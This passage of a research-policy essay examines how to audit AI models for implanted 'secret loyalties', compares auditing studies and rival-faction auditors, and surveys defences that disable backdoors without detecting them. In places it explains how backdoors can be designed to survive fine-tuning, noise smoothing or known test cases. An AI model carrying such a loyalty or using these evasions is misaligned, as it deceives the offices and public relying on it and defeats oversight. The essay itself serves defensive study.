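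If those rates held at lower concentrations, and one conversation in 10,000 were poisoned, a reviewer would have to read about 500 flagged conversations to find a poisoned one. At two minutes each, that would take about 17 hours. With one in a million, it would take about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. The samples are too small for these figures to be more than illustrations, but they suggest that spending more time reading the data improves the chance of finding poisoned conversations. One example may be enough, because there is no good reason for the training data to include a conversation in which the assistant encourages political violence.

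However, the poisoned data in this case was easy to recognise. A loyalty that only biased policy advice could come from examples that looked like ordinary policy advice, and asking in general terms whether the examples were concerning might not identify them. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that subliminal learning might escape this kind of screening altogether.

### Access, hints, effort and tools

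Access to training data gave auditors their clearest advantage. Three of Anthropic's teams used it to find the answer, and a simple screening prompt applied to the data picked out examples of a loyalty that auditors otherwise missed unless they knew the principal. In both cases, though, the data contained something a reader could recognise as strange.

The evidence on access to the model's weights is more mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator did best with tools that only needed to send text to the model, but they also cite a game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Lamerton and Roger didn't examine their models' internal activity. They think doing so might work better, because other researchers have detected backdoored models by training simple classifiers on it, though nobody yet knows whether this works on a model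 trained to be deceptive. None of these studies compares access to the weights with access to the data for the same loyalty. A regulator would need that comparison if a company offered only one kind of access.

The studies also gave auditors very different hints. Anthropic's teams received an example of the misbehaviour, while Lamerton and Roger's auditors received varying amounts of information, up to the whole answer. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), auditors searched for a misaligned model using hints that revealed parts of its unwanted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues gave no hints but allowed ten guesses. A success in one study is therefore not equivalent to a success in another. Only Lamerton and Roger changed what the auditor knew while keeping the models and tests broadly the same, so their study is the best evidence that a hint matters. It also suggests that one correct hint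 may achieve little on its own.

None of the studies measured effort separately. AuditBench comes closest, by comparing batches of prompts with the same techniques used by hand. On behaviours that batches of plain text reliably revealed, the investigator succeeded only about 15% of the time when it had to write the text itself. Some of that difference comes from persistence, since the investigator often ignored the tool, and some from skill, since the helper model also wrote more varied prompts. The batches made almost no difference when the models had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. Persistence seems to help a great deal against some hidden behaviours and very little against others, even when the auditor's access is the same.

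No tool was best for detecting every behaviour. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's reports, AuditBench's investigator recognised a model that deferred to mistaken users, up from 17 with chat alone. But the reports reduced the number of runs in which it recognised a model that withheld information to protect animals, from 60 to 37. An audit team would probably do better if its members used different tools and compared notes afterwards than if they all started with the same report.

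### What nobody varied

None of these studies varied the auditors' motives. Anthropic's teams were trying to win a game, the AI investigators were following instructions, and Lamerton and Roger were testing models they had built themselves. Nobody had a reason to avoid finding the objective. The experiments show that capable and willing auditors can fail, so *d* can be low even when *m* is close to one. They don't show how much worse an audit would do if the auditors preferred to find nothing, or how much better if they badly wanted to find something.

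A study of auditors' motives could borrow its design from Gujarat, where researchers changed auditors' incentives but kept the method of measuring pollution the same. Human teams could examine the same models with the same access and tools. Some would receive a flat fee, others would receive a bonus for each planted loyalty they found, and a third group would consist of political opponents of the supposed principal. The study would need to include clean models, so that false accusations could be counted as well as discoveries. It would also need some loyalties that are harder to detect than others, since a bonus may help auditors find some but not others. Sheshadri and colleagues have already released much of the material needed, including their models, investigator and scoring system.

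## What rivalry adds besides effort

Nobody has tested how AI auditors' motives affect their results, so the evidence about rivals comes from other fields, and it is mixed. Politically divided teams of Wikipedia editors tend to produce better articles, but courtroom experts score the same offender differently depending on which side they think has hired them.

Some invented figures show why it matters whether rivals do more than try hard. Suppose that replacing a lenient auditor with a rival team raises the chance of a hard, truthful search (*m*) from 30% to 95%. If such a search succeeds 60% of the time, the chance of exposure rises from 18% to 57%. If it succeeds 3% of the time, the chance of exposure rises from 0.9% to only 2.9%. But if the rivals also raised the success rate (*d*) from 3% to 12%, the chance of exposure would be about 11%.

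Rivals might raise *d* by naming more plausible suspects, bargaining for deeper access or bringing separate tools. They might also refuse to let anyone suppress a finding, which counts under *m* because it concerns what auditors report.

### Guessing whom the model serves

Politicians' opponents study them closely. An opposition researcher may know which donor, court case or district matters most to a senator, and so which conversations to try with a model that might be helping her.

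Narrowing the search for a loyalty could save a lot of work. Lamerton and Roger would have auditors who have no hint test every pairing of a possible principal with a possible situation, using, for example, 20 automated conversations per pairing. At that rate, 50 principals and 40 situations would require 40,000 conversations. A team that could narrow the search to ten of each would need 2,000.

Narrowing the search helps only if the right pairing is among those that remain. Lamerton and Roger's auditors did better once the researchers told them the correct principal, but nobody has measured how often a rival would guess it. Political rivals might also focus on each other's leaders and neglect everyone else, and the research on Wikipedia gives some reason to expect this.

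### Divided teams on Wikipedia

In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues examined the editing history of about 230,000 English-language Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They gave each editor a score from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. A team's polarisation was the variance of its members' scores. They measured quality with a program that sorts articles into six grades by their content alone.

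More polarised teams wrote better articles, even after the researchers controlled for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' average experience. A one-unit increase in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by 18.57 for political articles, 2.06 for social issues and 1.90 for science.

The figure for politics looks large because it describes a one-unit increase in variance, roughly the difference between a team whose members all have the same score and one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the regression used the same scale, an increase of 0.04 would raise the odds of a higher grade by about 12%.

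The political scores were also rough, with a correlation of only 0.35 with the party editors said they supported, among 28 Americans who answered a survey. A more serious problem is that the editors chose which articles to work on. People willing to collaborate with opponents may be better editors, and Shi and colleagues can't rule out that polarised teams assembled at random would do no better than homogeneous ones. This limitation applies directly to a rival-faction audit team, because a government would have to appoint it.

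The editors' discussion pages suggest how disagreement may help. Polarised teams argued at greater length but with fewer hostile outbursts, and cited Wikipedia's rules more often, particularly those requiring neutrality and forbidding original research. The most polarised third of teams used a 23.4% more varied vocabulary than the least polarised third, but covered a 5.6% narrower range of subjects.

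Long arguments between rival auditors could help when a finding is disputed, because one camp would look for innocent explanations and the other would test them. But rivalry could hurt the search for loyalties if it narrows the range of subjects the auditors investigate. A Republican and a Democrat might spend months on each other's leaders without asking the model anything about its developer's chief executive or a foreign government.

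One solution is to recruit people who suspect other principals. The Foundation for American Innovation expects executive agencies to look for loyalties to companies and foreign states, so agency staff could usefully join a team whose other members suspect the executive. An engineer from a competing AI company would have a reason to suspect the developer. The team could also set aside part of its budget to check for loyalties to principals whom no member nominated.

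Wikipedia's editors also had an easier task in one respect, since they could check a disputed sentence against its citation, while auditors who find nothing can't check what they missed. The study is therefore better evidence about how opposing auditors might handle a finding than about whether they would find anything.

### Bargaining for access

How much an auditor can see depends partly on negotiation. Casper and colleagues report that Google lobbied the European Union in 2021 over a draft of its AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features standard in older industries, including auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

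Auditors backed by a political party could press a company harder for access than a firm that wants repeat business. They could ask for hearings or publicly refuse to sign a report based on black-box tests. If both parties made the same demand, the company could hardly dismiss it as partisan. Auditors in the experiments got their clearest advantage from training data, so winning access to it might raise *d* more than any number of extra queries.

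There is good evidence that access helps auditors, but the idea that rivals would get more of it is conjecture. A company might refuse rivals access because people who want a scandal are likely to leak. Each party might also object to the other examining a model that its own officials use for sensitive work.

A law could give auditors access without any rivalry. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress to license independent organisations to verify frontier AI companies' safety. If such a law also entitled these organisations to examine training data for loyalties, a neutral team would start with access that rivals might have had to fight for.

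### Bringing separate tools

Two camps that distrust each other will probably want their own software, which could protect them from tampered tools as well as weak ones. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a language model's safety filter. The filter lost so little robustness that people testing it might not have noticed. The agenda recommends that governments obtain their evaluation tools independently of the systems they evaluate.

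How much a second tool adds depends on whether it fails on the same models as the first. If each tool has a 20% chance of finding a loyalty and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%. If they always fail together, it stays at 20%. If each tool has only a 3% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is just 5.9%, even when their failures are unrelated.

The two camps could easily end up with the same weaknesses. The Center for Human-AI Innovation in Society warns that an AI auditor trained on similar data to the model it checks may reproduce that model's biases instead of uncovering them. Two AI auditors could share biases in the same way. AuditBench's investigator was a Claude model, and Lamerton and Roger used Claude models to judge answers and screen data. If both camps used Claude models, they would be relying on one developer, which would be a problem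 if the suspect were also a Claude model.

AuditBench found that different tools exposed different behaviours, which supports using varied tools. But a neutral agency could also buy two tools. Rivals may be less likely to drop one to save money, though nobody has tested this.

### Refusing to bury a finding

A team that finds a loyalty still has to report it. In Gujarat, neutral auditors reported most violations once they had the right pay and someone checked their work, so opponents may add little where such checks exist. Opponents could matter more in a loyalty audit, where an outsider may not know there was anything to report.

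One opponent on an otherwise friendly team might not be enough. Some editors surveyed by Shi and colleagues described people who tried alone to correct articles maintained by a like-minded group. These conflicts were more bitter than balanced ones and often ended in bans. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, also treats political division among the Serbian edition's editors as a strength. This is weak evidence about audits, but it suggests that each camp should be able to publish its own findings and that nobody outside it should be able to remove its members.

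Opposing camps may also agree to stay silent if each has a leader with a loyal model to protect, because exposing one model may lead to the exposure of the other. Auditors from a third camp would make that agreement harder to keep.

### The same files, scored for different sides

An auditor who will never hide a true finding may still report a false one. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested something similar with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. They trained the experts to use two standard tests, then paid them to score files on sex offenders for what the experts believed was a real legal case.

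Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the deception. A retired lawyer met the experts for about 15 minutes and told half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. They all then scored the same three main files. Only four guessed that the case wasn't real.

On a checklist of psychopathic traits, the prosecution's experts scored each of the three offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement should produce a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3% of pairs. The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations, which means that if the scores followed a bell curve, a typical prosecution expert would score an offender higher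 than about 80% of defence experts would.

The experts didn't seem to be lying. When the researchers later showed them how their scores compared, the experts tended to think other kinds of experts were the vulnerable ones. Public-service experts suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. Not everyone showed a bias, as UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* notes, but a short conversation and a few hundred dollars were enough to affect the averages.

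Members of a rival-faction audit would have much stronger attachments, and they may also choose the work because of their views. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would work on capital cases for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. On average, they supported the death penalty less than colleagues who would work for anyone. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. Many people who volunteer to investigate a president may likewise already believe the worst of him.

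As a rough illustration, suppose that a neutral scorer would flag 5% of clean models as loyal, and that partisanship shifts scores toward the scorer's own side by half the largest effect in Murrie's study. The principal's opponents would then flag about 11% of clean models, and the principal's allies about 2%. The allies would also miss more real loyalties. Murrie's study had no neutral group, so it can't show whether one side or both moved away from an impartial score.

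Their experts also worked alone and never had to defend a score to an opponent, whereas Wikipedia's editors had to agree on a single article. That may partly explain why partisanship seems to help in one study and does harm in the other. If so, rival auditors should argue over shared evidence instead of submitting separate verdicts.

### Let partisans search, but not grade

Telling partisans to consider the other side's case probably isn't enough. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse for the defence, the prosecution side or the court. Half had to compare the possible explanations in a table, marking how well each piece of evidence fitted each one. Participants working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the allegation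 than those working for the prosecution side did, and using the table didn't significantly change this gap. But the side they worked for didn't significantly affect their overall credibility ratings, and the sample may have been too small to detect a small benefit from the table.

It may be better to separate the search from the test. Partisans could search for a loyalty however they liked, but an accusation would only lead to a test on new conversations. Both camps would agree beforehand on the number of conversations, the scoring method and the score that counts as evidence of loyalty.

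They should also agree on how to describe each possible result. Otzipka and Volbert cite research showing that experts report and interpret the same type of risk score differently depending on which side usually hires them. Fixed scoring rules seem to help. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias in Murrie's study appeared on both tests but was larger on the more subjective one.

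The second test would need matched controls, meaning clean models and comparable politicians, because clean models can also give answers that look loyal. Partisans could bias the choice of controls. An accuser might compare the senator with someone the model is bound to treat differently, while her allies might choose a close associate whom a loyal model would also favour. Each camp could choose half of the comparisons.

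The people grading the answers shouldn't know whom a finding would hurt. ASU Now's *Implicit bias* (2016) reports that many forensic laboratories have begun hiding from experts which side will use their findings. Auditors could replace the politicians' names in the transcripts and mix answers from suspect and clean models. This works less well if an answer mentions a policy or scandal that identifies the person.

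The developer shouldn't see the plan in advance either. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test cases can change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. The camps could publish only the plan's hash before the test, as in a joint coin flip, and reveal the plan afterward.

Suppose, again for illustration, that one model in ten has a loyalty, and that the opponents find 15% of those loyalties and wrongly accuse 11% of clean models. Only 13% of their accusations would be right. If a second test confirms 80% of the true accusations and 5% of the false ones, about 71% of confirmed accusations would be right, but a fifth of the loyalties the opponents found would go unconfirmed. The calculation also assumes that the second test's errors are independent of the first's, which is why the second test needs new conversations and different graders.

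### When even the enemies find nothing

A clean report from the principal's enemies suggests a harder search than one from a friendly inspector, because the enemies wanted to find something. But it doesn't suggest that a hard search would have found an implanted loyalty if there was one.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a secret loyalty before the audit, and that the auditors never report a clean model as loyal. If they detect a fraction *q* of loyalties, the probability that a model has one despite a clean report is

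0.10 × (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − 0.10 × *q*)

The table gives the result for three illustrative detection rates. The last column shows how much more an office could use the model before the extra use cancelled the audit's benefit, assuming that expected harm is proportional to both the probability of a loyalty and the amount of use.

| Loyalties the audit detects | Probability of a loyalty after a clean report | Extra use that cancels the benefit |
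|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 15% | 8.6% | 16% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 360% |

At a detection rate of 5%, the office learns almost nothing from an audit that finds nothing. If it then gives the model a tenth more work because "even the opposition found nothing", the audit has increased the expected harm. If no feasible search can detect a backdoor, the probability that one exists stays at 10% whoever conducts the audit.

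False assurance of this kind could be worse coming from rivals than from a lenient firm, whose reports readers already discount. To prevent it, auditors would have to explain how much assurance their report provides. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company.

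Such levels describe how thorough an audit was, but an office also needs to know how often an audit like it succeeds. The team could examine models with planted loyalties and publish its success rate alongside the clean report. If it found the loyalties in 3 of 20 models, the rate would be 15%, though with so few models the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 36%. The estimate would also apply only to loyalties like the planted ones.

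### Would a small chance of exposure deter anyone?

The Foundation for American Innovation claims that outside evaluation would discourage officials from pressing a lab to implant a loyalty, but it offers no data. Any deterrent effect would depend on the chance of exposure and on what the officials stand to gain and lose.

Suppose a principal gains *G* from a loyalty that stays hidden and loses *L* if someone exposes it. With a chance of exposure *P*, a principal who cares only about the average outcome will be deterred if *L* is more than (1 − *P*) ÷ *P* times *G*. For the figures at the start of this section's first example, the loss would have to exceed the gain by these factors:

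| Chance of exposure | How many times larger the loss must be |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 110 |
| 2.9% | 34 |
| 18% | 4.6 |
| 57% | 0.75 |

A small chance of exposure is most likely to deter the least dangerous principals. Even a 2.9% chance might be enough to deter an official who wants only slightly more favorable briefings. A leader who hopes to take over the government has far more to gain, and might escape punishment altogether by succeeding.

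False alarms weaken deterrence further, because an innocent person also risks an accusation. A potential principal is deterred by how much implanting a loyalty increases that risk. If rivals expose 2.9% of real loyalties but falsely accuse 2% of innocent people, and the public believes both kinds of accusation, the increase is about 0.9 percentage points. The lenient auditors in the first example provided roughly the same deterrence, if they made no false accusations.

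Repeated audits could raise the risk of exposure. Ten audits with a 2.9% chance each would expose about a quarter of loyalties if their results were independent, but ten audits that use the same inadequate method may all fail on the same model. Better methods are more promising than repetition. If the auditors keep a copy of every model's weights, a future team can examine an old model with tools that didn't exist when someone planted the loyalty. A principal with a long career ahead would have to worry about those tools too, unless the loyalty relied on a cryptographically undetectable backdoor.

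Government offices that use the model need to know that an audit detects only 5% of loyalties, but publishing the figure would also reveal it to potential principals, some of whom may have overestimated their risk of being caught. Keeping it secret would preserve their fear but would mislead the offices. Secrecy would probably not fool a well-advised principal for long, since researchers already publish how often their audits fail.

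## Whether a loyalty can be disabled without being found

An office that can't tell whether its model has a hidden loyalty might still be able to stop the loyalty from working. The cryptographer Or Zamir, who worked on the 2022 proofs, compared this to handwashing. People who wash their hands don't know whether there are germs on them, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm otherwise. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that such blind removal is possible for some kinds of model.

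Removing a hidden loyalty matters most where better detection can't help. If a backdoor is statistically undetectable, as Bogdanov and colleagues define it, faster computers won't help an auditor find it. Choudhary and colleagues conclude from their results that researchers should prioritise defences that neutralise backdoors without first identifying them. Such a defence would also produce no accusations, so a partisan couldn't misuse it to raise a false alarm, but it wouldn't expose the principal.

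### Getting a sum without asking for it

Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100, which means that every result wraps around to a number from 0 to 99. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and nobody knows which. A user who wants 27 + 45 could ask for it directly, but this may be one of the bad inputs, and asking again would give the same wrong answer. Instead, the user picks a random number, say 60, and makes three other calls:

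1. 27 + 60, which is 87.
2. 45 − 60, which is −15, or 85 modulo 100.
3. 87 + 85, which is 172, or 72 modulo 100.

The two 60s cancel, so 72 is also the answer to 27 + 45. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of going wrong, so the chance that at least one does is at most 45%. The user then repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, without ever learning which inputs are bad. Even if each round had a 45% chance of going wrong, the majority over 1,001 rounds would be wrong less than one time in 1,000.

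A real backdoor is harder to correct, because an attacker chooses where the errors fall. The attacker could make the program fail on every calculation that starts with 27, only 1% of all inputs, and the first call would then go wrong in every round. To withstand deliberate errors, a defence has to ask questions that each look, on their own, like a random draw from the ordinary inputs. An attacker who corrupted many of those would lower the model's overall accuracy, which the user could measure.

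### Keeping the model away from the real question

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a tax agency that buys a model to flag fraudulent filings. The model is 90% accurate, but the company that built it included a secret list of people whose filings it always passes. People on the list only have to file a return and don't need a key. The method is meant to deal with this case too, because its definition of a backdoor covers any adversarial behaviour on selected inputs that leaves average accuracy high. In principle, the definition includes situational loyalties, which the proofs of undetectability leave out.

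Suppose the true risk of fraud were a linear function of the numbers in a filing, so that it changed at a steady rate along any straight line through the space of possible filings. To score one person's return, the agency would generate two random filings on a straight line with it, have the model score those two, and extrapolate to the return. If the model gives 40 to the filing three steps away and 30 to the one two steps away, the return should score 10. The agency would repeat this along other lines and take the median. The model never receives the favoured person's return, so the secret list has no effect.

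This procedure needs no correctly labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the length of the filing. But it magnifies small errors, because the random filings usually lie far from the one that matters. The basic guarantee allows a final error of up to 20 times the number of entries in the filing, multiplied by the model's usual error. With 50 entries, a model normally accurate to within 0.1 points on a 100-point scale would be guaranteed accurate only to within 100 points, which is worthless because it covers the whole scale. An attacker can also control where the answer falls within the permitted range, so a subtle bias could remain.

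An improved version deals with part of this problem. The agency compares the model's scores with true scores on a random sample of filings, estimates the distortion and subtracts it. If nobody has tampered with the noise in the true scores, the remaining errors average zero for every person, so the attacker can't systematically favour anyone. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have a similar method for polynomials, which can describe curved relationships. This method uses more points on each line, and its errors grow much faster.

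Their strongest guarantee is for functions they call Fourier-heavy. Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "yes". In a Fourier-heavy function, every parity that contributes has at least a certain weight. The class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The defender queries the suspect model to learn which parities contribute, then measures their weights from correctly labelled data. An attacker who has changed only a few of the model's answers can't hide a heavy parity or create a false one. The defender ends up with a new model that is statistically almost the same whether or not the original had a backdoor.

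The suspect model has to be very accurate for this to work. For yes-or-no answers, the theorem allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)², where τ is the minimum weight. Since τ can't exceed 1, the limit is never above 0.7%. The tax agency's model is wrong 10% of the time, so the theorem would not apply to it.

### Relying on the true answers

None of these guarantees requires the agency to trust the suspect model. The agency can check that the model is accurate on average by testing it on a modest random sample. It must also assume that the true pattern of fraud is close to linear, polynomial or Fourier-heavy. This is safer than an assumption about the model, because the company can tamper with the model but not with the facts about who committed fraud. The theorems also assume that inputs are spread evenly over all the possibilities, which real tax filings are not.

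Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a defence secure if its output is essentially the same as that of a clean model drawn from a collection the defender chose without reference to the suspect model. The collection could be, for example, the models that honest training would produce. The output of a secure defence can still be wrong, but the attacker has almost no influence over it.

The defence also has to take fewer resources than training a new model, or the agency could replace the suspect one instead. Some functions rule out such a saving. If no pattern connects one answer to another, asking about random filings reveals nothing about the filing that matters. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that blind removal then needs about as much data as learning from scratch. They also cite an earlier theorem which implies that no method can do much better than learning from scratch if it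 has to work for every distribution of inputs.

### Judging each input as it arrives

Another way to disable a backdoor is to monitor the model's inputs without changing the model. If the monitor flags a request as a likely trigger, the office can discard the model's answer and give the work to a person. Detecting triggers is the defender's task in the game by Christiano and colleagues. The defender needs only the suspect model and a supply of ordinary inputs, without the true answers.

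The basic defence uses the model's normal behaviour to predict what it should do. Its success depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes at most one answer in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs and uses the model's answers to them to predict its answer to the suspicious input. The chance that the attacker changed any of the sampled answers is about 18%. If none were changed, the prediction reflects the original function and is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the model's actual answer.

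With enough repetitions, the defender's overall chance of a mistake is provably at most about 1.5% in this example. In general, the best achievable error is proportional to the VC dimension times the share of answers the attacker changed, until the defender can do no better than guess. Each prediction may take an enormous amount of computation unless an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples.

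A much quicker defence works for decision trees. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each further question halves the share of random inputs that follow the same path. If the backdoor changes at most one answer in a trillion, the trigger must pass through at least 40 questions across the original and backdoored trees combined, so it passes through at least 20 in one of them. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most 0.1% of random inputs pass through 20 or more questions, so that long path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender can flag any input that takes 20 questions or more.

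Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences that examine how a neural network computes its answer. They also describe an obstacle that Thomas Read found. He constructed a backdoored logical formula in which every part receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a search for rarely used parts would find nothing.

In the proof that programs in general have no efficient defence, the attacker uses obfuscation to hide a backdoor that changes just one answer. An efficient defender can't do noticeably better than guess. But a defender with the secret key the attacker used to build the original function could easily recognise the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that information about how a model was made may similarly help against obfuscation, which is another argument for overseeing training.

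### Noise that the developer expects

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analyse a simpler defence. The user makes several copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them and averages the results. If a backdoor key changes a loan application only slightly, the noisy copies of the original and altered applications will be much alike, and so will the averages. This takes only a few queries, and the averaged model stays about as accurate as the original model, provided that the true answers vary smoothly from one application to the next.

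The noise has to be larger than the change the key makes. If the key alters the loan amount by $5, noise of a few hundred dollars may mask it with little effect on honest decisions. But a developer who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to make a larger change. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, the noise needed to neutralise the backdoor could make the model useless for honest applicants too.

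Adding noise to a filing and averaging the model's answers would not disable the tax model's secret list. The attacker can make the model pass every filing close to the favoured person's, so the average would also be wrong. For this reason, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues query points spread over the whole range of inputs.

For text, the nearest equivalent may be to have a second model paraphrase each request. This could destroy a key that depends on exact wording, unless the developer had planned for paraphrasing. It would do little against a loyalty triggered by a disputed election, because a faithful paraphrase would still mention the dispute.

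### Backdoors that survive more training

An office could also fine-tune the model and hope that this damages the backdoor. Training normally uses gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the model's errors on the examples. A backdoor that never acts on ordinary examples has no effect on those errors, so training may leave it unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues find that most natural versions of their black-box backdoor survive for this reason.

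Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more general result. For any neural network, there is another of similar size, with one more layer, that computes the same function and that no amount of gradient descent will change, whatever the new training is meant to achieve. In practice, an office would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect and could reject the model as suspicious. A backdoor that survived while the rest of the model learned normally would be harder to notice. The paper leaves open how far its white-box undetectable backdoors can survive further training.

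Situational loyalties may be more vulnerable, since ordinary language can set them off. An office that didn't know the trigger could fine-tune its model on even-handed answers about elections, impeachments, wars and many other subjects. If one of these subjects was close enough to the trigger, the training might weaken the loyalty without anyone learning that it existed. But a loyalty that depended on several unusual details could remain intact. Whoever wrote the even-handed answers would also have an opportunity to implant a loyalty of their own.

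### After someone has seen a trigger

Blocking one known trigger is no use if the attacker can produce new ones. The defender then needs the general rule that separates triggers from other inputs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the defender can recover this rule when it enters the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples.

Poisoning works only if training on the labelled examples teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and get a working copy of that rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, poisoning can't install it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can influence the model only through the same labels.

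Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as they used more examples. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

Kaneko's result is encouraging for poisoned data, but it doesn't cover backdoors planted through the weights or the random numbers used in training. It also assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers. An investigation after an incident might provide these, but an auditor who has never seen the model misbehave doesn't have them.

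Examples of a loyalty would also be harder to label. Kaneko's models produced a fixed hostile sentence when triggered, so a simple text match could label every case. Nobody could label a slightly favourable briefing as reliably. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, the number of examples needed would, in theory, quadruple.

### Political advice has no answer key

The tax agency can eventually find out which filings were fraudulent, but no later discovery will settle whether a committee should have supported a senator's bill. The office therefore can't measure the average accuracy of the model's advice, or describe a clean adviser without making political choices. And no one knows how to combine a model's answers to random political questions into the right answer to a particular one, the way the answers to the three sums were combined to get 27 + 45.

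The two theories also fail to cover political loyalties. With a situational loyalty, the principal chooses the trigger and there may be no true answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the input, but their theory requires true answers that the attacker can't alter. Christiano and colleagues assume the trigger is chosen at random, though their theory doesn't need true answers.

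Much government work does have checkable answers, though. A model can extract a senator's votes from the record, add up the cost of her bill or translate a foreign report about it. The office could check for errors in these tasks without knowing whom they would benefit, by comparing several unrelated systems or reviewing a sample by hand. If staff used models only for such tasks and made the recommendations themselves, a loyalty would have fewer ways to affect the recommendations. A model could still influence staff by mentioning some true facts and leaving out others.

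For recommendations, an office might also keep the model from seeing the real question. Before asking for an assessment of a bill, it could replace the sponsor's name with one drawn at random from ten comparable senators, and restore the real name afterwards. Suppose one of the ten is the principal and the model rates her bills 10 points too high. Every senator's bills would then gain one point on average, so she would have no advantage over the other nine, even if the office didn't know which senator was the principal.

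This has none of the theorems' guarantees. The false name wouldn't help if the bill itself identified its sponsor, and it wouldn't affect a loyalty to a company that profits from the bill. The office would also lose legitimate information, such as the sponsor's record of getting similar bills passed.

### Who runs the defence

Blind removal has to be done by people the developer doesn't control, even if they aren't eager to find a loyalty. If they use noise, they have to keep the settings secret. An inspector who wanted the developer's next contract might tell the developer the noise level, and the developer could then deliver a model with a backdoor that withstands it.

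Auditors can protect the noise level better by choosing it after the model is finished than by trying to keep it secret during development. The developer would first deliver the final weights and publish their hash, and rival auditors would then draw the noise level by a joint coin flip. No one could leak the level while the developer was building the model, because it would not have been chosen yet. The developer can still guess the likely range, since too much noise would ruin the model's performance. The auditors would also need a new draw for every new version, because the developer may have learned the old setting by then.

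The defences of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues and of Christiano and colleagues don't need this secrecy, because their guarantees hold even if the attacker already knows the method, as long as the random draws are fresh. But they assume the model is a fixed function, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers could recognise a series of related queries and change the answers. The office would need to run its own copy, or have independent auditors confirm that the approved weights were producing the answers.

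Whoever supplies the reference material can also bias the result. In the method for Fourier-heavy functions, the cleaned model's weights come from labelled data, so a dishonest labeller could restore the old favouritism or introduce a new one. Whoever writes the even-handed answers for fine-tuning or compiles the list of comparable senators could do the same. Opposed camps could usefully check this material, since each would object to anything that favoured the other.

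Someone also has to keep the defence switched on. The 1,001 rounds of addition take 3,003 calls to produce one answer, so an official who benefits from a loyalty could turn the defence off and claim to be saving money. An opponent would have a reason to object, and could do so without finding the loyalty. An inspector could check whether someone had done the work, as with the waste-water samples in Gujarat.
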